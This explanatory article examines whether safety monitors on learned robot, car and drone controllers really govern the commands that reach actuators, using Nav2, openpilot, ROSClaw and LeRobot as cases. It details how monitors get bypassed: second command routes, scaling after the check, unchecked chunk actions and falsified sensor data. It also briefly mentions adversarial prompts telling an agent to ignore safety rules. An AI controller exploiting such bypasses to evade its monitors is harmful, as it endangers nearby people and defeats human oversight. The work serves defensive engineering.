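# Checking that safety monitors act on what a learned controller actually sends

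## Learned controllers, safety monitors and what it means for a monitor to be connected

A learned controller is a control policy that engineers train instead of writing its rules by hand. They may train it by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), by imitation of human demonstrations, or by adapting a large pretrained model so that it outputs movements. The controller sends commands to a machine such as a robot, car, aircraft or chemical plant. Engineers cannot easily review a large neural network line by line, as they do ordinary control code, so they usually add a simpler component, a monitor, which checks each command or the state of the machine against a safety condition and gives a verdict. The monitor protects people only if the command it checks is the one that reaches the motors, brakes or valves (the actuators), and only if an adverse verdict changes what the actuators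 do. Whether these conditions hold depends on the machine's wiring, software and configuration, and they can fail even when the monitor recognises danger well.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the usual reason for pairing a learned controller with a monitor. In commercial aviation, a designer has to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and neural networks are often too complex for such proofs. With a monitor, the proof can instead cover the monitor and the fallback, which is the trusted action or controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Both are much simpler than the learned controller, and nobody has to repeat the proof when that controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the learned controller itself.

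Suppose a wheeled robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second carries supplies along a hospital corridor. Its trained policy outputs a velocity, made up of a forward speed and a turn rate, twenty times a second. A monitor reads the robot's sensors and caps the forward speed at 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is within two metres. The policy's output is the proposed command, what the motors receive is the executed command, and the steps between them make up the command path.

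Some robots have roughly this arrangement. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots that run the ROS 2 software framework, has a component that filters velocity commands. In the example configuration in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot slows to 30% of its speed when more than three sensor points fall inside a box in front of it, and stops when they fall inside a smaller box.

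### Switching, shielding and filtering

Designers have three basic ways of turning a verdict into a different command. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the standard form of runtime assurance, though Hobbs and colleagues also use that term for filters. Simplex switches between whole controllers, with a monitor handing control from an unverified controller to a trusted fallback when safety is at risk. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, a decision module hands over when the proposed command would, within one time step, take the machine to a state from which the fallback can no longer guarantee safety. Their example is a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The rover's stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2a_{max})$, where $a_{max}$ is the maximum deceleration, and the fallback must take over while that distance is still shorter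 than the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the hospital robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.125 metres to stop from top speed. In the classic design the fallback then keeps control permanently, but Phan and colleagues hand control back once the machine is safely inside the region that the fallback can handle.

A shield works on individual actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They place the shield either before the controller, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces a chosen action only if that action would violate the specification. The position matters for connection because a list of safe speeds goes to the policy, not to the motors, and so protects people only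 if the software restricts the policy to the list.

A safety filter changes the proposed command as little as possible. In *FAITH* (2026) the filter takes the machine's state $s$ and the proposed action $a_{nom}$ and selects

$$\arg\min_{a} \|a - a_{nom}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(s,a) \le 0,$$

that is, the action closest to the proposal among those that satisfy the safety condition $B$. For the hospital robot near a person the condition is simply a speed of at most 0.3, so the filter outputs the smaller of 0.3 and the proposed speed and leaves the turn rate alone. Real filters often derive $B$ from a control barrier function, a function that is positive inside the safe region and that limits how fast the machine may approach the edge. Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. The formula then gives no answer, not even the least harmful one, and the designer needs a fallback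 after all. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) applies a filter of this kind at every time step to a vision-language-action model, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The corrections have a side effect there: they push the robot into situations unlike those in its training demonstrations.

### Four conditions for a connected monitor

All three designs come to nothing if the command path does not match the diagram. A monitor counts as connected when four conditions hold, each of which someone with access to the machine can test:

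1. The monitor receives the command that the actuator will execute if the monitor does not intervene.
2. No other route leads to the actuator.
3. The monitor's verdict changes what the actuator does.
4. The change comes in time.

On the hospital robot any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose a stage after the monitor multiplies every speed by a correction for heavy loads, and a technician has set the correction to two. When the monitor caps the speed at 0.3, the wheels turn at 0.6. Every command still goes through the monitor and the wheels slow down promptly, but the motors never receive the command the monitor approved. To guard against this, Nav2's instructions require the Collision Monitor to be the last link in the velocity chain. They also require the user to delete a renaming rule from the standard launch file, because that rule sends the output of the preceding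 component, the velocity smoother, straight to the channel that drives the robot. If someone starts the monitor but forgets to delete the rule, the monitor runs but receives nothing from the smoother, which breaks the first two conditions.

A second route to the motors, or bypass, can exist even when the monitor handles every ordinary velocity command correctly. For example, the hospital robot might have a docking program that drives the motors itself and that the policy can start. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework through which a language-model agent operates ROS 2 robots, lists common ways round a plain speed limit: other command channels, unvetted services and actions, and changes to the robot's parameters. The framework allows only listed interfaces and blocks everything else. In experiments on a small wheeled robot, the agent could publish velocities, request navigation to a point and read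 sensors, but could not call services or change parameters. Navigation requests are still a second route to the wheels. The velocity check applies to direct velocity commands, so presumably only the navigation software's own limits restrict speed during a navigation request.

People also open second routes for good reasons. Michael, who asked *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop* on a robotics forum, had found no way to get a robot moving again after the monitor stopped it except to send velocity commands directly to the robot. Nav2's designers allow for something similar. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the monitor stops sending zero velocity after a timeout, one second by default, partly to let systems outside Nav2 move the robot away from a near-collision.

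The easiest failure to picture is a monitor whose verdict has no effect. Suppose somebody leaves the hospital robot's monitor in a report-only mode after commissioning. It receives the right command, on the only route, well in time, and writes "person near, cap at 0.3" to a log while the robot passes at full speed. Nav2 supplies reporting and intervening as separate components. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, the Collision Detector works much like the Collision Monitor but only sends a message and leaves the robot's velocity alone. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an alarm cannot prevent harm unless some component has the authority to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that shows the difference, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times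 the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. A cockpit warning to pull up had no effect because the pilot was unconscious. The automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor can reach the correct verdict, and the motors can obey it, too late to prevent a collision. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second towards someone standing still, and its monitor takes 0.8 seconds to reach a verdict once the person is within two metres. Until then, the motors hold the last command they received. With an instant verdict, the robot would slow to 0.3 metres per second in 1.08 metres, leaving 0.92 metres to spare. With the delay, it first covers 1.2 metres at full speed and reaches the person at about 0.8 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example of a car two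 feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall but can no longer brake in time. The deadline for a verdict therefore depends on speed and braking power, so a delay that is harmless at walking pace may be fatal at a run.

### The no-bypass assumption and what rests on it

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, write the requirement down formally. At each step $t$ the monitor computes a certified set $\widehat{A}_t$ of actions that it will admit, and the controller proposes an action $g_t$. The executed action is

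$$a_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if } g_t \in \widehat{A}_t, \\ \text{fallback} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the controller has no other channel to the actuator. The certified set must also not depend on unverified information from the controller. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports high confidence then has a bypass that runs through the monitor itself.

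The model includes three of the four conditions explicitly. The action that the monitor checks against the set is the one the machine executes, a rejection triggers the fallback, and no other channel exists. The fourth condition, timing, is only implicit. The model advances in discrete steps and gives the verdict and the execution the same index $t$, so it cannot represent a verdict that arrives sixteen control cycles late, as in the corridor.

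Under this assumption Wan and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the machine violates its safety condition at any time up to a horizon $T$:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

The monitor does not have the machine's exact state, so it maintains a set of candidate states. $\Gamma$ bounds the chance that the true state ever falls outside that set. $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the chance that the computation at step $t$ allows an action that is unsafe for some state in the set; it is zero if the computation is deterministic and correct. $\eta$ covers the risk left over from design, such as the risk that the fallback does not work as its designers showed on paper.

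The bound has no term describing the controller, so it holds for every possible controller, including a hostile one and one swapped in halfway through a run. Retries after a rejection can undermine weaker guarantees, but not this one. Wan and colleagues recover Simplex switching, shields and barrier-function filters as special cases, so the assumption matters for all three designs.

The proof assumes that a controller's action reaches the machine only if it is in the certified set. If the set contains only safe actions, any controller action that reaches the machine is safe. If the controller proposes an action outside the set, the fallback takes over. A violation therefore requires an error in the state estimate, the set or the design, and the bound adds the probabilities of these three errors. A bypass makes the assumption false, because an action outside the set can then reach the motors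 even when the estimate, the set and the fallback all work correctly.

According to Wan and colleagues, if the controller can write directly to the actuator with probability $p$, the violation probability is at least $p$ times the rate at which the controller chooses unsafe actions, and nothing limits that rate. Suppose $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are each 0.0001 and the admission step is deterministic, which gives an upper bound of 0.0002. If a bypass is open 1% of the time and the controller chooses unsafe actions a fifth of the time, the violation probability is at least 0.002, ten times that bound. This result is a little too strong, because the paper itself notes that an action outside the safe set merely lacks a certificate and may be harmless. But the guarantee has to cover every controller, including one that drives at people.

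Adding $p$ to the bound as a fourth term does little to repair it, because $\Gamma$, $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta$ contain no information about $p$, which depends on the particular robot's wiring and configuration. A bypass can also make $\Gamma$ unreliable, because the monitor estimates the state partly from its record of executed actions, and that record may omit commands that bypassed the monitor.

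### Complete mediation

Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before robots had learned controllers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describes it as the core of access control today. For a robot, the object is the actuator and the access is a command. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, defining a guardrail as a layer that cannot be bypassed and that all plans and commands must cross before they reach the robot's hardware.

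An installed system may lack this property even if the definition requires it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies how software should authorise high-risk AI actions, lists complete mediation and the exclusion of other execution paths among the assumptions that each deployment must meet for itself. Ordinary operation will not show whether a deployment meets them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes attempts to use them. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) adds that if a command can take an unobserved route, records of the normal route cannot distinguish safe operation from an undetected bypass. For example, a month of logs from the hospital robot's monitor could show every speed near people under the cap even if the docking program had driven past patients at full speed every night.

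### Connected, but wrong

A monitor can meet all four conditions and still let the robot hit someone. If the sensors miss a person crouching behind a trolley, the monitor correctly receives a command for 1.5 metres per second, detects nobody nearby, and passes the command on. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a common case where the filter and the planner use the same corrupted camera stream or map, so both fail together. In Wan and colleagues' bound, such errors are included in $\Gamma$ and $\varepsilon_t$. Better sensors or an independent camera reduce these errors, but they do not fix a docking program that bypasses the monitor.

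The two failures look the same to someone in the corridor, who sees only that the robot passed a person too fast. Telling them apart requires a record of the proposed command, the executed command and the monitor's verdict. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also calls for logs that keep the two commands separate, but its reason is that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy. One can also test the monitor's connection without relying on perception, by forcing the verdict "person near" and measuring whether the wheels slow down.

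A fault caused by old sensor data could be called either a wrong judgement or a late one. If the scanner's readings are half a second out of date, the monitor responds promptly, but to where the person was half a second ago. Measuring the whole delay, from when a person steps into range to when the wheels slow, catches the fault whichever way it is classified.

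## Tracing the command path and deciding where the monitor sits

The four conditions for a connected monitor all concern the command path, but a system diagram often shows only the path its designer intended. To find the real path, an engineer starts at the actuator and works back. At each point, the engineer lists every program or device that can write a value there and notes what each one does to the value before passing it on. The engineer then traces those writers in the same way, until every branch ends at the learned controller, a person or a fixed program. Tracing forwards from the learned controller is quicker, but it finds only the routes that begin there.

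### Working back from the motors

If the hospital robot uses Nav2's standard channels, the trace might look like this:

1. Each wheel turns in response to current from a motor drive. The drive runs a fast control loop that compares the wheel's measured speed with a target speed and adjusts the current.
2. The target speeds arrive as messages on the robot's internal bus. Two programs send them: the base driver and the docking program.
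3. The base driver converts a forward speed $v$ and a turn rate $\omega$ into a speed for each wheel, $v - \omega L/2$ and $v + \omega L/2$, where $L$ is the distance between the wheels. It also applies the correction for heavy loads.
4. The base driver reads `cmd_vel`, the channel for velocity commands. Two programs write to it: the monitor and a joystick program that staff use to move the robot by hand.
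5. The monitor reads `cmd_vel_smoothed`, which carries the output of the velocity smoother. The smoother limits acceleration and interpolates between commands. ROS Index, a directory of ROS packages, gives the example of a planner that sends 20 commands a second and a smoother that turns them into 100.
6. The smoother reads the output of the policy's wrapper, the code around the neural network. The network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the wrapper unnormalises them, meaning that it converts them into physical units. Here an output of $x$ becomes a forward speed of $0.75(x+1)$ metres per second.

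The trace shows two writers that the monitor never checks (the docking program and the joystick) and one change that happens after the check (the load correction). The joystick may be an acceptable exception when a nurse is holding it, but the docking program is harder to excuse because the policy can start it. ROS 2 can list the programs currently writing to a channel, but a list made at noon will miss a program that runs only at night. The engineer therefore also has to search the code and the launch files.

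Many robot arm policies output a change in position, such as two centimetres to the left, and software adds it to the current position to get an absolute target. A monitor that enforces workspace limits needs either that target or its own accurate measurement of the current position, so that it can add the change itself.

The order of the steps matters as much as the list of them. Suppose the smoother limits deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, for comfort, and the monitor sits before it. When a person appears two metres ahead, the monitor immediately cuts the command from 1.5 to 0.3 metres per second. The smoother spreads that cut over 2.4 seconds. The robot would need 2.16 metres to slow down that gradually, so it reaches the person still moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the monitor sits after the smoother, the cut goes straight to the base driver.

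*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz et al., 2026) describes a real command path in enough detail to trace. Milo is a four-legged robot whose learned navigation policy produces a command four times a second. A control loop running ten times a second repeats the last command until the next one arrives. A safety filter slows or stops the robot near obstacles. Software then scales the filtered command to the blind handler's preferred walking speed and sends it to the robot. Because the scaling comes after the filter, it can undo a reduced speed, just as the load correction does on the hospital robot. It can't undo a stop, because a speed of zero stays zero when scaled.

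### Four places for a monitor

Designers can put a monitor at four points along such a path.

| Placement | What it can check | What can get round it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the policy or its training wrapper | The policy's own output, often in normalised units | Every other writer, every later change, and a deployment without the wrapper | The executed command |
| Software node before the driver | Commands in physical units from every program routed through it | Programs that write to the driver's channel or straight to the motors | Guaranteed timing, and usually the purpose of the command |
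| Gateway on the vehicle bus | Every message that crosses the gateway | Other buses, devices on the actuator's side, altered firmware | The scene around the machine, unless it has its own sensors |
| The actuator's own electronics | The torque, current or speed of one actuator | False inputs, such as a wrong vehicle speed | The scene, and the state of the other actuators |

Fewer command paths bypass a monitor close to the actuator, but that monitor has less information for judging commands. A check inside the policy's wrapper can use the camera images, the task and the planned route, but it is the easiest to omit. For example, a team may train the policy in a simulator whose wrapper clips dangerous actions and then install only the network on the robot.

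At the other end of the path, a motor drive is the last component to control its wheel, but it has no data about the other one. A robot with wheels half a metre apart, moving at 0.3 metres per second and turning at one radian per second, runs its wheels at 0.05 and 0.55 metres per second. A limit of 0.3 on each wheel would block this legitimate turn, while a limit of 0.55 would let the robot drive straight at a person at nearly twice the permitted 0.3. An actuator's limits can also depend on data from elsewhere. Power steering in many cars accepts much larger torques at parking speed, so a false speed message can raise the limit on a motorway.

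A gateway has to sit in a break in the CAN bus, the shared line on which a car's control computers exchange messages. Every device on the bus receives every message, so a device that is merely plugged in can read messages and add its own, but it cannot block a message from another device. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) describes cutting the lines between a control module and the bus and inserting a controller that intercepts and changes the module's messages.

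### openpilot: limits in separate firmware

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, combines a gateway with the car's own electronics. A neural network predicts a path from camera images, and control software turns the path into steering and speed commands and then into bus messages. The messages go to the panda, a small interface device with its own processor and firmware. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a variable in that firmware, `controls_allowed`, determines whether control messages may go out to the car. Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. The firmware also restricts how openpilot may use the messages. Since openpilot sends only message types that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, the limits built into the car apply as well.

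Developers can therefore change the neural network, the tuning or even the main computer without affecting these protections, as long as they don't change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

The protection is narrow, however. comma.ai's current documentation page, *Safety*, gives two main requirements: the driver can retake control at once, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. Under the steering limit, maximum actuation moves the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, use an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds in their simulations of openpilot. With that reaction time, a car steering wrongly at the limit would be well out of its lane before an average driver responded.

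The same simulations suggest that a check on message values can do little without information about the road. The simulator does not include the panda's checks, so a developer who tests openpilot there without adding them is testing a different command path from the one in the car. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the checks in software, with accelerations limited to between −3.5 and 2 metres per second squared. A command to keep accelerating gently towards a stationary car lies within that range. When the team falsified the perceived distance to the car ahead, a simulated driver prevented 40% of accidents alone and 45% with the range check. For falsified steering, the figures were 48% and 46%.

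When they falsified both at once, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the range check and automatic emergency braking lowered that to about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the braking system, which had priority over the driver. Their own results make that doubtful, because the driver and the range check prevented only 38% without emergency braking. Whatever the cause, a trace should record which writer's command takes effect when two protections act at the same time.

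What can bypass the panda depends on the car. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for connecting to cars, the wiring harness joins two of the car's buses and splits one of them to send openpilot's messages. The panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until software selects a safety mode. Release firmware disables an all-output mode, but anyone who compiles their own firmware can turn it on. Under comma.ai's rules, modified versions that change the safety code may not use the openpilot trademark and must keep and pass the full test suite. An engineer tracing the path still has to check which firmware the car's panda runs. The trace should also include the car's factory protections, since Chen and colleagues note that some cars switch off automatic emergency braking when the driver-assistance system is active.

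### Nav2 and ROSClaw: two checks in software

The Nav2 Collision Monitor is a software node just before the driver. On a robot with extra stages, Nav2's general rule for keeping the monitor last in the velocity chain is that whichever node would otherwise publish to `cmd_vel` must publish to the monitor's input channel instead. This rule covers the hospital robot's joystick program but not the docking program, which sends its messages further down, so someone would have to rewrite the docking program to send velocities through the monitor.

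A node on a general-purpose processor cannot guarantee its timing. Nav2 reports typical processing times of 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan and up to about 21 for a large cloud of 3D points. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves about three centimetres in 21 milliseconds, so typical delays hardly matter, but a busy processor may take longer. Nav2 states that the monitor does not provide hard real-time safety certification, and offers it to users who lack safety-rated scanners and controllers.

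ROSClaw places its check much further from the motors. A language-model agent operates the robot by calling tools, such as one that publishes a velocity, and a hook runs before every call. The hook rejects any direct velocity command above 1.0 metre per second or 1.5 radians per second and returns the reason to the agent, which can then replan. Of 400 trials with adversarial prompts, such as an instruction to ignore the safety rules, 97 produced at least one blocked command, and *ROSClaw* reports that no command outside the policy got through. That result is based on the hook's own decisions, so it would not include a command that never reached the hook.

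A check at this distance runs once per tool call. The language model takes one to three seconds per turn, during which a robot at the speed limit travels one to three metres. *ROSClaw* therefore leaves reactive obstacle avoidance to dedicated controllers. An independent emergency stop halts the robot regardless of what the agent does. Its command path needs to be traced separately, because the stop helps only if its signal reaches the motors and no later command can override it.

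Combining two reasonable designs can create a bypass. ROSClaw publishes the agent's velocities to `cmd_vel`, the channel that carries the Collision Monitor's output in Nav2's default arrangement. On a robot that ran both this way, the agent's commands would reach the base without passing through the Collision Monitor. The problem shows up at step 4 of a trace from the motors, where `cmd_vel` has two writers. The fix, under Nav2's rule, is to send the agent's velocities to the monitor's input.

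### Desired and applied actions

Some robot interfaces have separate names for the proposed and executed commands. In the Open Dynamic Robot Initiative's *Desired vs Applied Action*, the desired action is what the user's program submits. The robot's driver may alter it, for example to limit torque or speed, and the result is the applied action. A program can call `get_applied_action()` to get the applied action. If the hospital robot had such an interface, with the monitor inside its driver, the desired speed near a person might be 1.5 and the applied speed 0.3.

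"Applied command" has to refer to a specific point on the path. Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, issues control commands that contain a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration. If the vehicle takes pedal or torque commands instead, a converter translates Autoware's commands into those. A monitor might approve an acceleration of one metre per second squared while an inaccurate converter presses the pedal hard enough to produce two. Logs should therefore record the applied command after the last conversion, preferably alongside the measured speed or current.

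### When the monitor shares the controller's inputs

Placement also affects where a monitor gets its information. If the monitor uses the same camera stream or state estimate as the controller, an error in that input can make both fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Chen and colleagues falsified the distance to the car ahead and compared emergency braking that used this distance with braking that used an independent sensor. Their system computes the time to collision, the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, and brakes when that time falls below thresholds that depend on the car's speed. A car at 50 miles per hour that is 18 metres behind one at 30 has about two seconds left, which calls for full braking. With the 38 metres of error that they injected at close range, the computed time rises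 above six seconds, too long to trigger even the first stage of braking. Braking that used the falsified distance prevented 19% of accidents, and braking with an independent sensor prevented all of them. The system with falsified data braked in only 19% of runs, so the brakes themselves were not at fault.

The designs above differ on this point. The Collision Monitor reads the robot's sensors directly and does not use Nav2's obstacle map, and Milo's filter reads raw laser scans, so a map error affects neither. A dirty scanner, however, could give bad data to both Milo's filter and the policy. The panda does not use the camera.

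Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested a monitor with independent inputs on a simulated electricity network. The controller is a language-model agent or any other program that requests permission for solar generators to export more power. Too much export pushes the local voltage over its limit of 1.05 times the nominal value. An ordinary gate uses a model of the network and an estimate of its present state to calculate the voltage after the change, and runs statistical tests for bad data. The controller relies on the same model and estimate. An attacker who controls the solar generators' reported data can lower the estimated voltage while barely affecting the statistical tests.

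Xia's gate adds readings from up to four electricity meters that the attacker does not control. At each meter $j$ it requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat{v}_j \le V_{\max},$$

where $y_j$ is the metered voltage and $\Delta\hat{v}_j$ the rise that the model predicts. For example, if the true voltage is 1.045, the falsified estimate 1.035 and the predicted rise 0.012, the ordinary gate calculates 1.047 and approves, while the new gate calculates 1.057 and refuses. The gate picks the meters where it predicts the largest rise, because an attacker could push a critical point off a list ranked by estimated voltage. As a last step it applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the measured response with the prediction.

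Xia ran 1,654 requests, all close to the limit. Under attack, the ordinary gate approved 95% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 3.1%. The new gate also rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate, although every safe request lay within 1% of the limit, where meter error matters most. The obvious simpler remedies did poorly. Reading the compromised generators' voltages again left 94% of unsafe requests approved, since the attacker repeated the false values. A safety margin of 1% cut unsafe approvals to 22% but rejected every safe request.

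How the gate used the independent readings mattered as much as having them. Xia compared the direct check, without the trial step, to a state estimator that was given the same four meters. When both were tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The estimator averaged the true readings with many false ones, so the true readings corrected only about a sixth of the error. Giving the generators' data much less weight closed most of the gap, but the designer has to know in advance which source to distrust.

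The gate was also not fully independent, because its model calculated each generator's spare capacity from the output that the generator itself reported. By reporting output near the maximum, an attacker could make the predicted rise look small, and 87% of unsafe requests then passed. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the operator's own settings. Attacks tailored to the repaired gate still got 20% through, compared with 78% for the estimator with the same meters. If records assigned a generator to the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the error carried over to the meters, and the new gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, down from 42%.

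In another experiment, Xia gave agents the gate as a tool, first as an option and then as a requirement. Two Claude models already called it in at least 93% of episodes when it was optional, and requiring it did not measurably reduce their violations. A simple script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when it was optional. When it was mandatory, the script caused none, but it also got no power released.

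The percentages come from one simulated network with deliberately difficult requests, and meter readings that take minutes would be too slow for steering a robot. But the hospital robot's monitor could have the same weakness as Xia's first design. Nav2's Collision Monitor can set the size of its stop zone from the commanded velocity. Suppose the load correction doubles every speed after the monitor. A command of 0.7 metres per second then selects a zone for a robot that needs about 25 centimetres to stop, but the robot moves at 1.4 metres per second and needs 98 centimetres. Measuring speed at the wheels would give the monitor the robot's actual speed.

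## Faults in code and configuration that leave a check without effect

Tracing the command path shows where a check sits, but one line of code or one setting can still leave it without effect, and this is hard to notice in normal operation. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a safety filter simulates the movements that a robot arm's policy proposes and lets the arm carry them out if the simulation shows no violation. The filter departed from the proposal at only 3.6% of decisions on one set of tasks and 4.9% on another, so if a programmer had forgotten to connect its output, the arm would have done the same thing at more than 95% of decisions. A quick test therefore has to create a case in which the monitor must act, and then measure what the motors do.

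### The code computes a safe command and sends the original

Suppose the hospital robot's control loop contains these lines:

```python
safe = monitor.limit(cmd)               # 1.5 becomes 0.3
log.info("capped at %.1f", safe.speed)
base.send(cmd)                          # still 1.5
```

A limit function can work correctly, pass its unit tests and log a cap of 0.3 whenever somebody comes near, while the wheels still receive 1.5. One possible cause is a line that reads only `monitor.limit(cmd)`, which has no effect on the command sent if the function returns a new command and leaves `cmd` unchanged. The call may also be missing altogether, because a programmer or a coding agent wrote the function and its tests but never added it to the control loop. The tests still pass because they call the function directly.

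A tester can expose all of these faults at once by making `limit` return zero for every input and then commanding the robot to drive. If the robot moves, the motors are getting their commands from somewhere other than `limit`.

### A second program writes to the motors

In the current source code of Nav2's Collision Monitor (*collision_monitor_node.cpp*), a stop sets the forward, sideways and turning speeds to zero, even if the command was to reverse. A robot that faces a wall therefore can't back away from it. This is why Michael, the Nav2 user, commanded the base directly to get a robot out of a safety stop.

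The forum reply suggested zones that change with the commanded velocity. In Nav2's example configuration, the zone for driving forward extends 35 centimetres ahead of the robot's reference point, and the zone for reversing extends only 20 centimetres ahead. With an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead, the monitor blocks forward commands but lets the robot reverse, so the bypass isn't needed. Michael answered that these zones didn't seem to be available for Humble, an older ROS 2 release.

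People also create second routes for commands to save time. osrbot's *nav2 speed optimization*, a guide to faster driving with Nav2, removes the velocity smoother so that the controller publishes directly to `cmd_vel`. It mentions a trade-off over velocity and acceleration limits. On a robot with a Collision Monitor downstream of the smoother, the same edit would also bypass the monitor.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for training and running robot policies, once had a class in which two pieces of code sent goal positions to the motors. *Add safety limits on relative action target (#373)*, the code change that introduced a limit on joint movements, puts the limit in one of them, a function named `send_action`. The other, the loop for steering the arm by hand, would have bypassed the limit. The same change replaces that loop's direct write to the motors with a call to `send_action`.

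The robot moves while the monitor's log shows "stop" or stays empty. A tester can find the other program sending commands by triggering a stop, leaving the obstacle in place and starting every other program that can move the robot, one at a time. Each trial should last several seconds because Nav2's monitor by default stops sending zero-velocity commands after one second, and from then on they no longer compete with another program's commands.

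### The value changes after the check

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed 569 bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots, in *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. In one PX4 bug, the software limited the aircraft's pitch (its nose-up or nose-down angle) and then added an offset. With a limit of 15 degrees and an offset of 3, the aircraft could pitch up to 18. The fix subtracts the offset from the limits beforehand. In another PX4 bug, the software lacked a limit check after computing the target velocity, and the drone flew away. These bugs were in ordinary control code, but a learned controller's commands usually pass through similar code.

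Scaling has to come before the limit too. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on real robots, includes a simulation prototype that multiplies the policy's output by 2, adds a default joint angle and then clips the result to the joint's range. Clipping the raw output at 0.5 instead would still let the joint move 1.0 radian from its default.

Mismatched rates cause a subtler version of this fault. In *How should 10 Hz GR00T relative actions be aligned*, chenjason7026 asked how to connect GR00T, an Nvidia robot model running ten times a second, to a controller running thirty times a second. According to the reply, the controller can hold each target position for three ticks or interpolate between targets. Holding a position is harmless, but if the software treats the output as a movement and adds it at every tick, an approved movement of 2 centimetres becomes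 6.

GR00T outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The reply warned that relative entries in a chunk are usually measured from the same starting point, so entries of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres mean the arm should move 3 centimetres in total. Software that adds them up moves it 6 centimetres. The user had also considered using a multiplier to make up for the difference in rates. The reply advised against it, and a multiplier applied after the monitor would repeat the hospital robot's load-correction fault.

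The average of two approved actions can be unsafe. In Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025), the robot's software merges each new chunk of actions with the rest of the previous one, optionally by taking a weighted average. Suppose the old chunk would take the robot 10 centimetres to the left of a post and the new one 10 centimetres to the right. A monitor could rightly approve both, but an equal average would send the robot straight towards the post.

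This type of fault usually leaves a pattern in the measurements, which a tester can find by commanding a value exactly at the limit and comparing it with what the actuator does. A constant ratio suggests a scaling or unit error (a factor of 57.3 means somebody mixed up degrees and radians), and a constant difference suggests an offset. Averaging leaves no such pattern, so testing for it requires two chunks, one on each side of an obstacle.

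### The monitor checks only the first action of a chunk

The robot in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* receives chunks of ten actions, which cover half a second, and executes five before it queries the policy again. Suppose the hospital robot worked the same way, and someone had adapted its old one-action monitor like this:

```python
chunk = policy(observation)
chunk[0] = monitor.limit(chunk[0])
for action in chunk[:5]:
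    base.send(action)
```

Near a person, the monitor caps the first action in the chunk at 0.3 metres per second but leaves the next four at 1.5, so the commanded speed averages 1.26 metres per second. The monitor runs on schedule and logs a correct cap each time. An onlooker might notice a twitch four times a second. If a smoother then processes the actions, the robot just seems a little slower than usual. A test chunk with a dangerous value in third place and harmless values around it exposes the fault immediately.

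Researchers have tried several ways of covering the rest of the chunk. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filters each chunk as a whole when the policy delivers it. Its formula rewards smooth motion and closeness to the original chunk, and penalises safety violations without forbidding them, so the filtered chunk can still contain one. A check at delivery also can't account for a person who steps in afterwards.

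*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) avoids that problem by running its filter at a high rate throughout the chunk, which keeps the robot on the planned path while enforcing the safety limits. Comparable earlier filters accepted only a single goal position where the robot comes to rest, so they could not be used to check a chunk. The step-by-step filter in *Intervention-Robust VLA* also covers every action.

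### An old command runs later

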